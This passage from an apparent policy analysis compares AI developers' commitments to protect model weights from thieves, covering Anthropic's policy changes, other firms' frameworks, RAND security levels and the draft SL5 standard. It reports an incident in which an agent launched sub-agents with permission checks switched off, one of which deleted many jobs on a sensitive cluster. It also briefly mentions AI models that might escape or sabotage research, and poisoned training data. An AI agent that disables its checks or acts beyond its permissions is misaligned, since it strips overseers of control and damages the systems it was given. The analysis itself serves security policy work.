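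The change also made it unclear whether Anthropic has promised to stop outsiders who steal the weights by bribing an engineer with access to them. ASL-3 covered organised cybercrime groups but not such an engineer. Bribery is a realistic option for a crime syndicate, according to RAND's scores.

The timing also looked bad. The policy at the time required Anthropic to have the safeguards in place before it released such a model, and Anthropic narrowed that requirement eight days before it had to comply. This doesn't prove that Anthropic would have failed to meet the older requirement.

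### What Anthropic commits to and what it only recommends

Before 2026, the policy also included a planned ASL-4 security standard to protect the weights from state-level adversaries. Anthropic had not written the standard, but it had committed to having the required safeguards before going further. When Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, it replaced this approach with two columns. One lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and the other lists what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low.

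| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan for security | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 |
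| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research projects; central logs of all critical AI development | Roughly SL4, with controls on insiders up to and including the chief executive |

Anthropic's own column includes attackers backed by the strongest states only as a subject of research. The company commits to funding and completing "moonshot" projects that explore security against "the world's best-resourced attackers", but it could complete them all and still be unable to stop such an attacker.

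Under the SL4 recommendation, developers should be able to stop the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime. Companies or states within such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. RAND grades attackers only by what they can do, whereas under Anthropic's version a treaty could lower the security a developer needs even if no attacker became weaker.

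*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it lacked the required safeguards, but did not lower any safeguard it already had. The February 2026 change removed a promise about future models, and the main consequence of breaking it, without making anyone's weights easier to steal.

Anthropic kept some conditional commitments for "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its industry recommendations. It will delay development as needed to meet that requirement. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence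 that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, delaying development if necessary. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to copy it but won't necessarily delay development.

Anthropic's more concrete plans are in a public roadmap of goals, which it says are not hard commitments. If it misses one, it only has to say so. One goal was to build a prototype of its main systems under extreme security, including isolation from outside networks, to see how much this would reduce productivity. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the deadline from the middle of that month to 30 September so that it could put the resources into more ordinary improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which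 powerful AI might arrive. On 19 October it said that it had broadly met the goal, though it had not concentrated on physical security, and that it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Its largest security goal is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027.

The policy provides for limited outside checking. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were good. A fuller outside review is compulsory only if a risk report covers a highly capable model and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can also request one. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not requested one and thought it should next time.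 The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether the company has assessed the risk adequately.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its 186-page risk report on 14 August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the report, an appendix describes ASL-3 as protection against cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage. The appendix calls sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel chains of zero-days "out of scope". Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers.

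The February report contains nearly the same exclusions, though press coverage in December treated them as an admission. Anthropic explained in February that stopping these attackers would take more investment in security than it had yet made. In August, it gave reasons for expecting the problem to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies, and models are improving faster than defences, which helps determined attackers. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive each time the company closes a legitimate or semi-legitimate way of getting at a model's abilities, as it does by tightening checks on customers or making distillation harder.

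Meanwhile, the models have become more worth stealing. Tests before the release of Claude Mythos 5 showed a large advance in its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and Anthropic restricted it to invited users. The publicly available Fable 5 has the same weights but more filters, so anyone who stole them would have Mythos 5 without the filters. Yet the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a model's hacking ability alone never obliges Anthropic to stop a stronger class of thief.

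The report also contains some evidence about how well Anthropic monitors its own staff. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor covered by automated monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. It thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, though its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. The incident was not an attempt to steal model weights, which separate systems guard, but it gives Anthropic good reason to be cautious about promising to catch a deliberate insider.

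The August report gives readers less information for judging the controls than the February report did. Both list the same ten controls, but in August Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which six. In February it marked a redaction on only one.

### Google DeepMind's borrowed levels

Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels (SLs) instead of writing its own list of attackers. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework assigned a level to each capability threshold: SL2 for models that could substantially help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially accelerated AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of a team of AI researchers.

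Using RAND's levels is a concise way to specify attackers precisely, because RAND has already described them. But DeepMind asked only for controls "generally aligned" with each level, so it isn't clear whether a company would have to meet RAND's definition, follow its list of measures or do something close to either.

Companies can also require quite different levels of security for the same danger. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, DeepMind asked for SL2, which is not meant to stop organised crime, while Anthropic's ASL-3 is meant to stop it. DeepMind saved its strongest security for automated research, where a theft could give a rival developer or state the means to catch up.

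DeepMind described the measures as "recommendations for the industry collectively" and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did the same. It argued that one company's security does little for society if comparable models elsewhere are easy to steal. Anthropic took much the same position a year later, but kept a minimum that doesn't depend on what other developers do.

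### OpenAI's list of practices

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework named no attacker. Its "High" security standard applied to models that reached the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The standard consisted of broad practices such as modelling threats, controlling access, securing the supply chain and building several layers of defence. It also called for independent audits and public summaries of their findings.

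This is a loose baseline requirement. An auditor could check that OpenAI had several layers of defence, but the framework gave no way to tell how many it needed. Someone at OpenAI must have had particular attackers in mind, since modelling threats means working out who might attack and how, but the public didn't learn who they were. As a result, nobody outside OpenAI could say whether a theft by a criminal gang or a bribed engineer would mean the company had failed to meet its own standard.

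The 2025 framework did not yet have a security standard for the next threshold, "Critical". OpenAI said it would halt further development of any model that reached this threshold until it had specified a standard. In cybersecurity, the threshold included models that could find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities.

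OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. Before doing so, it would have to confirm the facts rigorously, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it. It would also have to remain more protective than the other developer. These terms are stricter than DeepMind's, but a company whose safeguards are only slightly better than a careless competitor's may still have poor security.

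### Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Amazon

Microsoft's February 2025 framework came close to RAND's SL3. Microsoft would secure models rated high-risk against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, with no exemption for insiders with access to the weights. For critical-risk models, Microsoft listed some likely measures, such as hardened workstations and physical limits on outgoing data, but said the industry's security practices needed to mature first.

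In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said its security could already keep a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. Taken literally, this is a very strong claim, because the phrase covers everyone from a teenager to a criminal syndicate. xAI published little that would let anyone test it.

Meta's and Amazon's February 2025 frameworks did not specify which attackers their security must stop. Meta said it would protect its most dangerous models against hacking as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, so the level of protection depended on feasibility and cost rather than on an attacker's abilities. It has also published the weights of many of its less dangerous models, so nobody needs to steal them. Amazon relied mainly on the security practices of its cloud business.

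| Company and version | Attacker named | Trigger | Outside check of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Most non-state attackers, but not insiders with access to weights | Significant help with chemical or biological weapons | Yearly review of procedures; fuller review in some cases |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Those of RAND's SL2 to SL4, as recommendations | Weapons or cyberattacks (SL2), faster AI research (SL3), automated AI research (SL4) | None required |
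| OpenAI, April 2025 | None | "High" capability in any of three areas | Independent audits |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Most cybercrime groups and insiders | High risk rating | None required |
| xAI, August 2025 | A "motivated non-state actor" | None; described as already in place | None required |
| Meta, February 2025 | None | High or critical risk rating | None required |
| Amazon, February 2025 | None | A critical capability threshold | None required |

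No company in the table needs outside approval of its security before training or releasing a model. All seven documents began as voluntary policies, although some laws now require such frameworks. The EU's code of practice also requires signatories to state a Security Goal that identifies the attackers they mean to stop.

### Do companies change the attacker when they can't stop it?

Critics say that a company that chooses which attackers it must stop will choose weaker ones when the deadline arrives. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, partly because its commitments have been specific enough for people to notice changes. Days before its ASL-3 standard took effect, Anthropic excluded more insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop. In 2026, it changed protection against state attackers from something it expected to require of itself into a recommendation for all AI developers.

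Mowshowitz expects more of this. He thinks that if a model technically crosses a developer's risk threshold but seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't technically crossed the threshold, and he accepts that they should sometimes relax a rule when they have good evidence. He objects to relaxing rules while a release is pending. Committing in advance is useful because people in a hurry are good at finding reasons why a rule shouldn't apply to them.

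Some critics think Anthropic is not even stopping the attackers still on its list, which includes corporate espionage teams. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this must include any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that Anthropic probably couldn't stop them. These three companies matter because Anthropic offers its main models through their cloud platforms, according to the February risk report. One reply to the post was that the May 2025 amendment had put this threat out of scope.

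Whether Anthropic broke its policy depends on what "corporate espionage teams" means, so the post doesn't establish that it did. Anthropic presumably meant something like a competitor hiring a few hackers, not one of the richest companies in the world attacking a model on its own machines. But the policy doesn't say how capable a corporate spy must be before Anthropic is no longer expected to stop them. RAND's categories would have resolved most of this ambiguity.

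Anthropic responds to the wider criticism by arguing that high security at one company slows that company down without making the world much safer, because the risk to society depends on all the developers together. If a careful company stops to put safeguards in place while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. ynet also reports that stronger security could be very costly for the companies.

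This argument works when several developers have equally useful models, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are five such developers, and a state has a 50 per cent chance of stealing each one's model in a given year. If the attempts are independent, the state has a 97 per cent chance of stealing at least one. If a single developer cuts its own risk to 5 per cent at enormous expense, the state's chance falls only to 94 per cent. If all five do so, it falls to 23 per cent. But if the state wants one developer's model because the others can't match it, better security at that company alone cuts the risk from 50 per cent to 5 per cent.

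So the argument is strong only when the leading models are interchangeable. Anthropic's commitment for when it has a clear lead is consistent with this reasoning. A developer only a few months ahead is a harder case, because its lead isn't secure enough for it to take time for security, but its weights may still be the best ones to steal.

The argument also depends on how much security measures slow development. Anthropic's example is a company that pauses development altogether, but most security measures slow work by less than that. Anthropic's isolated prototype was meant to measure the slowdown, but the October update doesn't give a figure, so outsiders can't tell whether SL4 would slow a developer by a few per cent or by half. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom Faisal quotes, thinks the companies could do much more and should be required to.

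In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that if the industry recommendations describe what it would take to keep everyone safe, a company that does less is by its own account not doing enough. Anthropic largely accepts this. It says it can't guarantee the safety of very advanced AI on its own, and that the best solution is for third parties to judge all the relevant developers.

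Until that happens, the companies' promises depend on what they know about each other. DeepMind might follow its own recommendations if others do, and Anthropic will match its competitors if it has strong evidence that they are all secure. But developers keep the details of their security secret, so a company that had reached SL4 would struggle to prove it to a competitor, which could keep waiting for evidence.

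## The SL5 standard and the proposed national sprint to reach it

None of the seven company frameworks commits a developer to stopping a leading state's top-priority operation, which RAND calls OC5. In 2024 RAND thought nobody could yet achieve SL5, the matching security level. Two projects, a proposal for a US government programme and a draft technical standard, have since tried to work out what a developer would have to build, buy and hire to reach SL5. Both aim to make SL5 an option for developers without requiring it.

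### A national sprint

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, published Sella Nevo's proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, in 2025. Nevo is the first author of RAND's report on model weights. He argues that if US national security suddenly depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would be years away from being able to do it. He wants the government to start before anyone knows whether that protection will be needed. The White House's National Security Council and Office of Science and Technology Policy would coordinate the work over two to three years.

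| Area | Main proposals | Agencies with a leading part |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit the code AI companies rely on, rewrite insecure parts, and make it easier to prove mathematically that programs behave as intended | NSA, CISA, DARPA |
| Hardware | Share government anti-tampering technology with industry, develop more secure components, map the supply chain | National Science Foundation, DARPA, Commerce Department |
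| Staff | Screen people with sensitive access, tighten that access, protect staff from threats | CISA, Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
| Facilities | Study feasibility, build small pilot sites, then full-scale secure data centres | Defense and Energy Departments |
| Shared operations | Attack AI systems in regular exercises, pass intelligence about threats to companies | NSA, US Cyber Command, CIA |

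The data centres would be the most expensive part. Nevo expects full-scale construction to cost tens of billions of dollars but gives no total for the whole programme. The government would own the sites and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

The pilot sites would come first and could run models but not train them from scratch. Besides testing the technology, they could be used in an emergency to house models that turn out, after training, to need much better protection. This precaution is sensible because a developer may not know what a model can do until it is finished, and by then it's too late to start building a secure facility.

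Nevo also wants the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical break-ins and real employees' credentials. These exercises would test companies' security better than any test they can buy, but would still fall well short of an OC5 attack.

According to Nevo, developing these tools wouldn't in itself slow AI down, because companies could leave them unused until they were needed. The government could later require companies to adopt them, pay companies to do so, or leave the choice to them. That makes the proposal easier to support, but it puts off the question of who decides when to use the tools. Like Mitch and colleagues, Nevo thinks companies underinvest in security because they are racing each other and bear only part of the harm from a breach. Both reasons would still apply once the tools were ready, so a developer might still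 not want SL5 even if a sprint removed the excuse that it is impossible.

### The task force

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists, started work in March 2025. Its leaders were Lisa Thiergart, previously an AI governance researcher, and Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that housed it. In *Security*, a talk given that May, Thiergart (2025) said the task force had around 40 members. The institute's page for the project, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives about 50, split between an executive track for decision-makers and a technical track for engineers. By March 2026 the technical track alone had 100 people, from AI developers, government and data-centre companies. A 2026 profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, calls the group a "tech lab" and Thiergart its chief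 executive.

The task force wants US developers to be able to switch to SL5 soon after deciding to do so. It has variously given the delay as up to six months, three to six months, and one to three months (the last in *Lisa Thiergart*, a staff profile from the Institute for Security and Technology). The weights would have weaker protection during any of these delays, so a developer would have to decide well before the model became a top-priority target.

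### What the standard contains

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 and called it a preliminary draft. The web edition (SL5 Task Force, 2026), updated on 4 June, lists 43 controls in ten families.

The standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, which the standards agency NIST maintains. Many controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. An overlay fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance for a particular use, leaving the original text unchanged. For example, one control requires vestibules with two sets of interlocking doors, to stop anyone slipping in behind an authorised person, but leaves the locations blank. The SL5 overlay requires them at every entrance and exit of the most secure areas.

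Thiergart and colleagues chose this format because high-security organisations already use the catalogue and can easily see what SL5 would add. But the number of controls is a poor measure of the work involved. Ten of the 43 mostly refer the reader to NIST's existing guidance on supply chains, while a single control on buying chips may require a manufacturer to redesign its product. A company could satisfy all 43 and still fall short of SL5, because it would also need most of the controls in existing government rules for highly secure systems, and the draft doesn't yet map out those controls.

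SL5 is meant to stop attackers in RAND's OC5 category. The proposal mainly concerns a developer that is close to fully automating its AI research. At that point, according to the proposal, the research a model does inside the company is worth more than what customers pay to use it, and rival states have strong reasons to steal the model or sabotage the research.

Besides model weights, the standard covers research and software that could help a rival build a similar model, inputs an attacker could poison, and outputs a rival could use for distillation. Security here means keeping these assets secret, unaltered and available. Thiergart and colleagues also count AI models that try to escape or sabotage research as a kind of insider, though this version of the standard has no measures specifically against them.

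The SL5 standard specifies the attacker that companies must stop, but lets each company decide which of its models are "covered", meaning that they need SL5 protection. Each company therefore chooses when to start defending against that attacker, and one that wanted to avoid the expense could set its threshold for coverage too high for any current model to reach.

Version 0.1 focuses on facilities, hardware and staff because these take longest to arrange. A company can install new software in weeks, but it may need years to construct a shielded building, get security features into a new chip or vet a workforce. Thiergart and colleagues say preparations must begin now for SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029. That may still be too late for the use they have in mind, since they also cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology concedes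 on its page that, on the default path, automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5.

### From a patient intruder to an isolated network

An OC5 attacker would probably have a stock of zero-days, so the standard doesn't rely on firewalls to keep such an attacker out. The original NIST control on network boundaries lets an organisation connect to the outside world through guarded gateways, but the overlay forbids any external connection for the network on which a company develops, trains and runs its covered models.

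Inside that network, the weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", smaller isolated zones that contain as little software as possible. Nobody may write and run code interactively there. All code needs testing and a cryptographic signature before it enters. If one of Larkfield's eighty engineers took a bribe, they couldn't just log in and copy the files. They would have to get a copying program through the tests or get a second person to approve the export, because the standard requires two people for sensitive operations on the weights. But a state can afford to bribe two people, so this control depends on how well the company vets its staff.

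The last line of defence is a physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave. In RAND's example, the limit would stretch the theft of a two-terabyte file to 23 days, which helps only if somebody notices in time. Thiergart and colleagues want the limit to work even if nobody notices, and an OC5 attacker can wait for years. To make the same theft take three years, the enclave's total output would have to stay below about 21 kilobytes per second. A company that expected the weights to be worthless after a year could allow three times as much.

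A limit of 21 kilobytes per second would hamper a company automating its research. It is enough for the uncompressed text of about a hundred AI agents, assuming each produces 50 four-byte word fragments a second. Compression would raise the number several times, but the company may want far more agents than that. The agents' experiments have to run outside the enclave, so the code for every experiment also counts toward the limit. The paper suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or sending out only a general plan for weaker models to carry out. It doesn't set a figure for the limit, which it lists as an open question.

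The limit does not protect algorithmic insights, some of which are just a couple of lines of code, as Thiergart noted in her talk. The company has to rely on its staff and its other controls to protect those insights.

### From a hijacked server to a chip nobody sells

Accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, normally work inside a host computer that controls them. An attacker who takes over the host may be able to read the weights from the accelerator's memory. Encrypting the weights in storage doesn't prevent this, because the chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them.

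Under the standard, the accelerator must block the host from reading protected memory, whatever software the host is running. Other controls address other attacks. Encryption between chips protects data from someone who taps the cables. A rule that the chip runs only signed code keeps out the attacker's own programs, and tamper protection is meant to detect someone who opens the chip. The chip must also be able to prove its identity and settings cryptographically, so that another machine can check them before sending it any data. Before accepting a delivery, the company tests a sample of the chips to check that these features work.

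No company can buy all this yet. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on a protected part of the host's processor to isolate memory and verify code, and the makers of commercial chips don't claim that their products resist physical attacks. Current chips also can't prevent what the authors call a composition attack, in which an intruder runs a series of individually approved operations that together leak the data. In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, the chip's firmware checks the order of operations. Another approach is to allow only large, pre-assembled operations already checked for leaks. This wouldn't need the manufacturer's help but might complicate the company's own work.

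Manufacturers have to add such features before they send a design to the factory, and the process takes years. The standard therefore calls for companies to put the requirements in their purchase contracts while the chip is still being designed. A very large customer might manage that, but Larkfield, which rents its servers, would have little influence over a chip manufacturer and might have to wait until a bigger developer asked for the same features.

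Some vendors are working on parts of the problem. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a scheme from OPAQUE that ties a model's weights to specified machines, though its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips. Only the government and its contractors can get the encryption devices that NSA certifies to its highest standard or use the US programme of trusted chip factories. The draft SL5 standard instead requires two lower-grade encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, on every link between sites.

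### What it would do to research

Neither Nevo nor the task force has published an estimate of how much SL5 would slow a developer down. Judging by the individual requirements, the slowdown would probably be large.

People may use the isolated network only from a "Red Zone", an area built to the government's specifications for rooms that hold secret intelligence. A Red Zone can be in a city such as San Francisco. This concession is important because Thiergart had warned that engineers would refuse to move to a data centre in the desert. But a Red Zone cannot have windows unless safety rules require them, and wireless devices, cameras and video calls are forbidden.

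At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and only people with the highest of the standard's five clearances may enter without an escort. Taken literally, this rule would be hard for a normal research team to follow. The highest clearance is for custodians of the weights, so a researcher who works on the isolated network but never touches the weights would need either that clearance or a custodian to escort them all day. This may be unintended, and a later version could fix it.

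The restrictions on training could matter more. Each Weight Enclave has to be in a single building, and no network may directly connect two enclaves. Anything too large for the data limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Developers that spread one training run across several data centres would have to stop, or find a way to do it by delivering disks between sites. The standard's speculative example is training in which the sites synchronise once a day by exchanging disks.

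Selling access to the model would be difficult too. In 2025, Thiergart thought it was an open question whether a company could keep running models at all under SL5. The draft lets a company run covered models for its own research, but on a network with no outside connection, so customers can't reach them. To sell access to the same model, the company would need a second copy of the weights somewhere less secure, and a thief would target that copy. RAND's version of SL5 had made an exception for weights in production use. The task force's stricter version makes sense only if the company earns more from its model's research than from customers, or is willing to keep its best model to itself.

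### What the authors haven't settled

Thiergart and colleagues highlight three unresolved questions with large consequences. The first is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Thiergart said in her talk that official clearances are too slow for the industry and that many of its key technical staff aren't US citizens. The draft instead calls for employees to fill in a form modelled on the government's background questionnaire and, for more sensitive jobs, for the company to interview them and their references. The checks would be repeated every 13 to 18 months. But an interviewer without the state's records and powers has little chance of catching a trained spy, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict the monitoring of employees after they are vetted.

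They also don't know whether anyone can reliably detect data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model, and they acknowledge that the best available detectors aren't good enough against a sophisticated attacker. The standard requires all outside data to be held in a separate area for automatic screening, with people reviewing some or all of what the software flags. The third doubt is whether encryption can secure long-distance connections against the strongest states, even with two devices on every link.

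Government officials accredit rooms for secret intelligence, but under the SL5 standard the company's own chief security officer or site manager does the accrediting. The appendix raises the question of whether this self-certification provides any meaningful assurance. The record of US defence contractors, which attested to their own compliance with far simpler cybersecurity rules, gives some reason to doubt that it does. The standard is also voluntary and has no penalties for companies that certify themselves wrongly.

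Translating a description of the attacker into a list of controls makes some checks easier, since an outside auditor could verify whether a room has windows or a network has an external connection. But the draft lets each company set many of the numbers, so two developers could both claim to follow it even if one let data out of its enclaves a hundred times faster than the other.

### Who has taken it up

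Large developers have helped write the standard. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, their former counterpart at Google DeepMind, and the head of security at Fluidstack, a company that runs AI data centres. A former NSA cybersecurity director also contributed. Being listed doesn't imply endorsement, according to the document. According to the MATS profile, the task force is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers.

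This shows considerable interest, but not adoption. The highest RAND level in any of the seven company frameworks is SL4, which appears only as a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic has taken a partial step by prototyping its own isolated environment. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from the US intelligence agencies. This shows that they take spies seriously, but a company can hire former intelligence officers without planning to meet any particular standard.

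NIST, a US government agency, is separately writing its own AI overlays on the same catalogue, but from a very different starting point. Its January outline assumes that organisations have already put in place its baseline for systems of moderate importance (NIST, 2026). NIST stated in an earlier paper that the overlays are voluntary. It has also drafted guidance on securing AI data centres, which the law firm Wiley described in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

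*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden backdoors in AI models, recommends that NIST write voluntary standards for frontier developers in three grades, the upper two matching SL4 and SL5. These standards would grade protection by the attacker it must stop, as the task force does, and would have the backing of an official body.

In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few of the most advanced were perhaps doing some of what SL4 requires. The reviews that Faisal described in December 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The two assessments used different methods, so comparing them doesn't show how much developers progressed in between. If the reviews are right, both companies would have to move up at least two levels in about two or three years to meet the task force's target.

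## Whether companies can stop the most capable states without government help

Nevo's sprint relies on government agencies at every stage, while the task force's draft tries to manage without official clearances or government inspectors. Behind that difference is an argument about whether a private company could ever hold off a leading state by itself. The case that it couldn't usually has three premises:

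1. A leading state's top-priority operation can beat any defence a company could build alone.
2. The missing means belong to the state. They include intelligence about attackers, thorough vetting of staff, realistic attack tests and legal powers.
3. Companies won't pay for protection when most of the benefit goes to other people.

These premises don't all lead to the same remedy. If a company lacks the means to stop a state, the government would have to lend it some. That wouldn't be necessary for a company that has the means but finds the job too expensive, which might do it if the government paid or compelled it. People who say that companies "can't" stop states often mean a mixture of the two. On the evidence so far, it's roughly true that companies can't meet SL5 without government help, but the obstacle to SL4 is more that they are unwilling to pay what it costs.

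### What RAND said about SL5

RAND (2024) said that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that putting all its measures in place "will likely require assistance from the national security community".

When RAND called SL5 impossible, it meant only that nobody could yet buy what was needed. It left out of its SL5 list anything that required novel research or might not be feasible, so what remained was mostly engineering. One example is a device that would let a company run a model for customers without exposing the weights, modelled on the hardware that guards encryption keys. A rich company could pay someone to develop such a device.

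RAND hedged the sentence about assistance and didn't explain it much, because government action was outside the report's scope. A company can buy most of what is on the SL5 list, including more guards, an isolated network and equipment that masks stray signals. The clearest exception is protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most closely held intelligence. A company can copy the building rules, as the task force has done, but it can't run the clearance system.

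RAND's summary of SL4 has no such sentence. SL4 still requires security staff who have dealt with intelligence agencies, a team that can find zero-days itself, and compliance with the US government's strictest standard for commercial cloud services. Companies can hire those people and meet that standard, but RAND warns that SL4 takes "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the levels below.

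A former member of Anthropic's security team took a similar view of SL5 in a talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. The speaker said that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development and would probably require government involvement, both for expertise and because companies have the wrong incentives. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says more mildly that companies "need not take on these challenges alone".

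OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards for AI. That claim is about who should decide, and a company could accept it while believing it can protect its own servers without government help.

### Whether a state's best operation beats any private defence

States run cyber operations on a scale that no AI company's security team matches. RAND cites an FBI director's suggestion that China has more than 175,000 hackers, a US Defense Department budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million.

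But a state spreads those resources over all its targets. Even an OC5 operation has a budget of at most $1 billion, on top of the tools and access the state already has. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on what frontier developers should do about security. A company of that size could probably outspend the operation against it, even though its valuation isn't cash.

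The state's main advantages are that it needs only one way in and can wait. According to RAND, most intruders of this class stay hidden for years, so a company may spend heavily on defence without ever learning whether it worked.

Companies that sell the public access to their models must also connect them to the internet, and Nevo told AI Frontiers (*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, 2025) that there is no reliable way to do this and know that nobody can extract the weights. After decades of trial and error, cryptographers know that a machine can use a secret key 100 million times without revealing it, but nobody has comparable confidence that a model can answer customers' questions without exposing its weights.

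This supports the premise, but it is a weak argument for government help, because the government has no known solution either. It protects its most sensitive systems by keeping them off the internet, which companies can do on their own.

Intruders also get into government systems. RAND's examples of severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security include Iran's nuclear programme and several US intelligence agencies, among them the NSA and the CIA. Soviet spies also got the design of the atomic bomb out of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, where, according to AI Frontiers, scientists lived on site with their families and the authorities monitored all their communication with the outside world.

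If it is literally true that nothing a company could build would stop a top-priority operation, the record of governments gives little reason to expect that their help would. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that state help lowers the chance of theft by more than a company could manage alone. That is all SL5 requires, given RAND's cautious definition. Famous breaches don't refute the weaker claim, because agencies don't announce the attacks they stop, so outsiders can't work out the failure rate.

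### What only a state can supply

Some of the missing means are harder for a company to replace than others.

Intelligence about attackers is probably the strongest argument that companies need government help. A company sees only the attacks that reach its own network, and notices only some of those. An intelligence agency may learn what a foreign service is planning by reading its messages, which a company can't lawfully do. Most attacks by the most capable states apparently never become public, so the cases companies can learn from are unrepresentative. Companies can hire former intelligence officers, but their knowledge will go out of date. Intelligence is one of the easiest kinds of help for a government to share, although someone at the company needs a clearance to receive it.

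To vet someone, government investigators search criminal and financial records, and they sometimes interview friends and family or use a polygraph. According to AI Frontiers, the standard check can take months or years, and by one measure nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. Investigators might never clear a large share of the people a developer wants to hire.

Nevo replies that most work at an AI company doesn't require direct access to a frontier model's full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. If Larkfield cut the number of engineers who can read its weight files from eighty to ten, the government would have only ten people to vet.

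Vetting also fails, as it did with Edward Snowden, who held a US security clearance when he took the NSA's files in 2013. Neuberger, who was the agency's chief risk officer after the leak, told AI Frontiers that the NSA had to accept that "trusted insiders could pose real threats". It began to require two authorised people to approve sensitive decisions, monitored staff for unusual behaviour and introduced independent audits. Any company can do all of this without government help, and Anthropic already requires a second person to approve access to its weights. The NSA's experience therefore supports internal controls more than official clearances.

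Only a government could stage a realistic OC4 attack. Without such a test, a company might reach SL4 but could not be confident that it had. Companies therefore need government help more to verify SL4 than to reach it.

Companies lack the legal power to arrest spies, expel diplomats or impose sanctions. These powers matter because RAND's estimates of whether an attack will succeed take account of the attacker's willingness to go ahead, given the costs and risks. A government that threatened to punish theft could therefore make a successful attack less likely, even if the company's own security stayed the same. It can also post soldiers at a data centre to stop an armed break-in. But deterrence is unreliable here, because states constantly spy on one another despite the threat of punishment, and they may accept the expulsion of a few diplomats in exchange for a stolen model.

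### How much is a question of price

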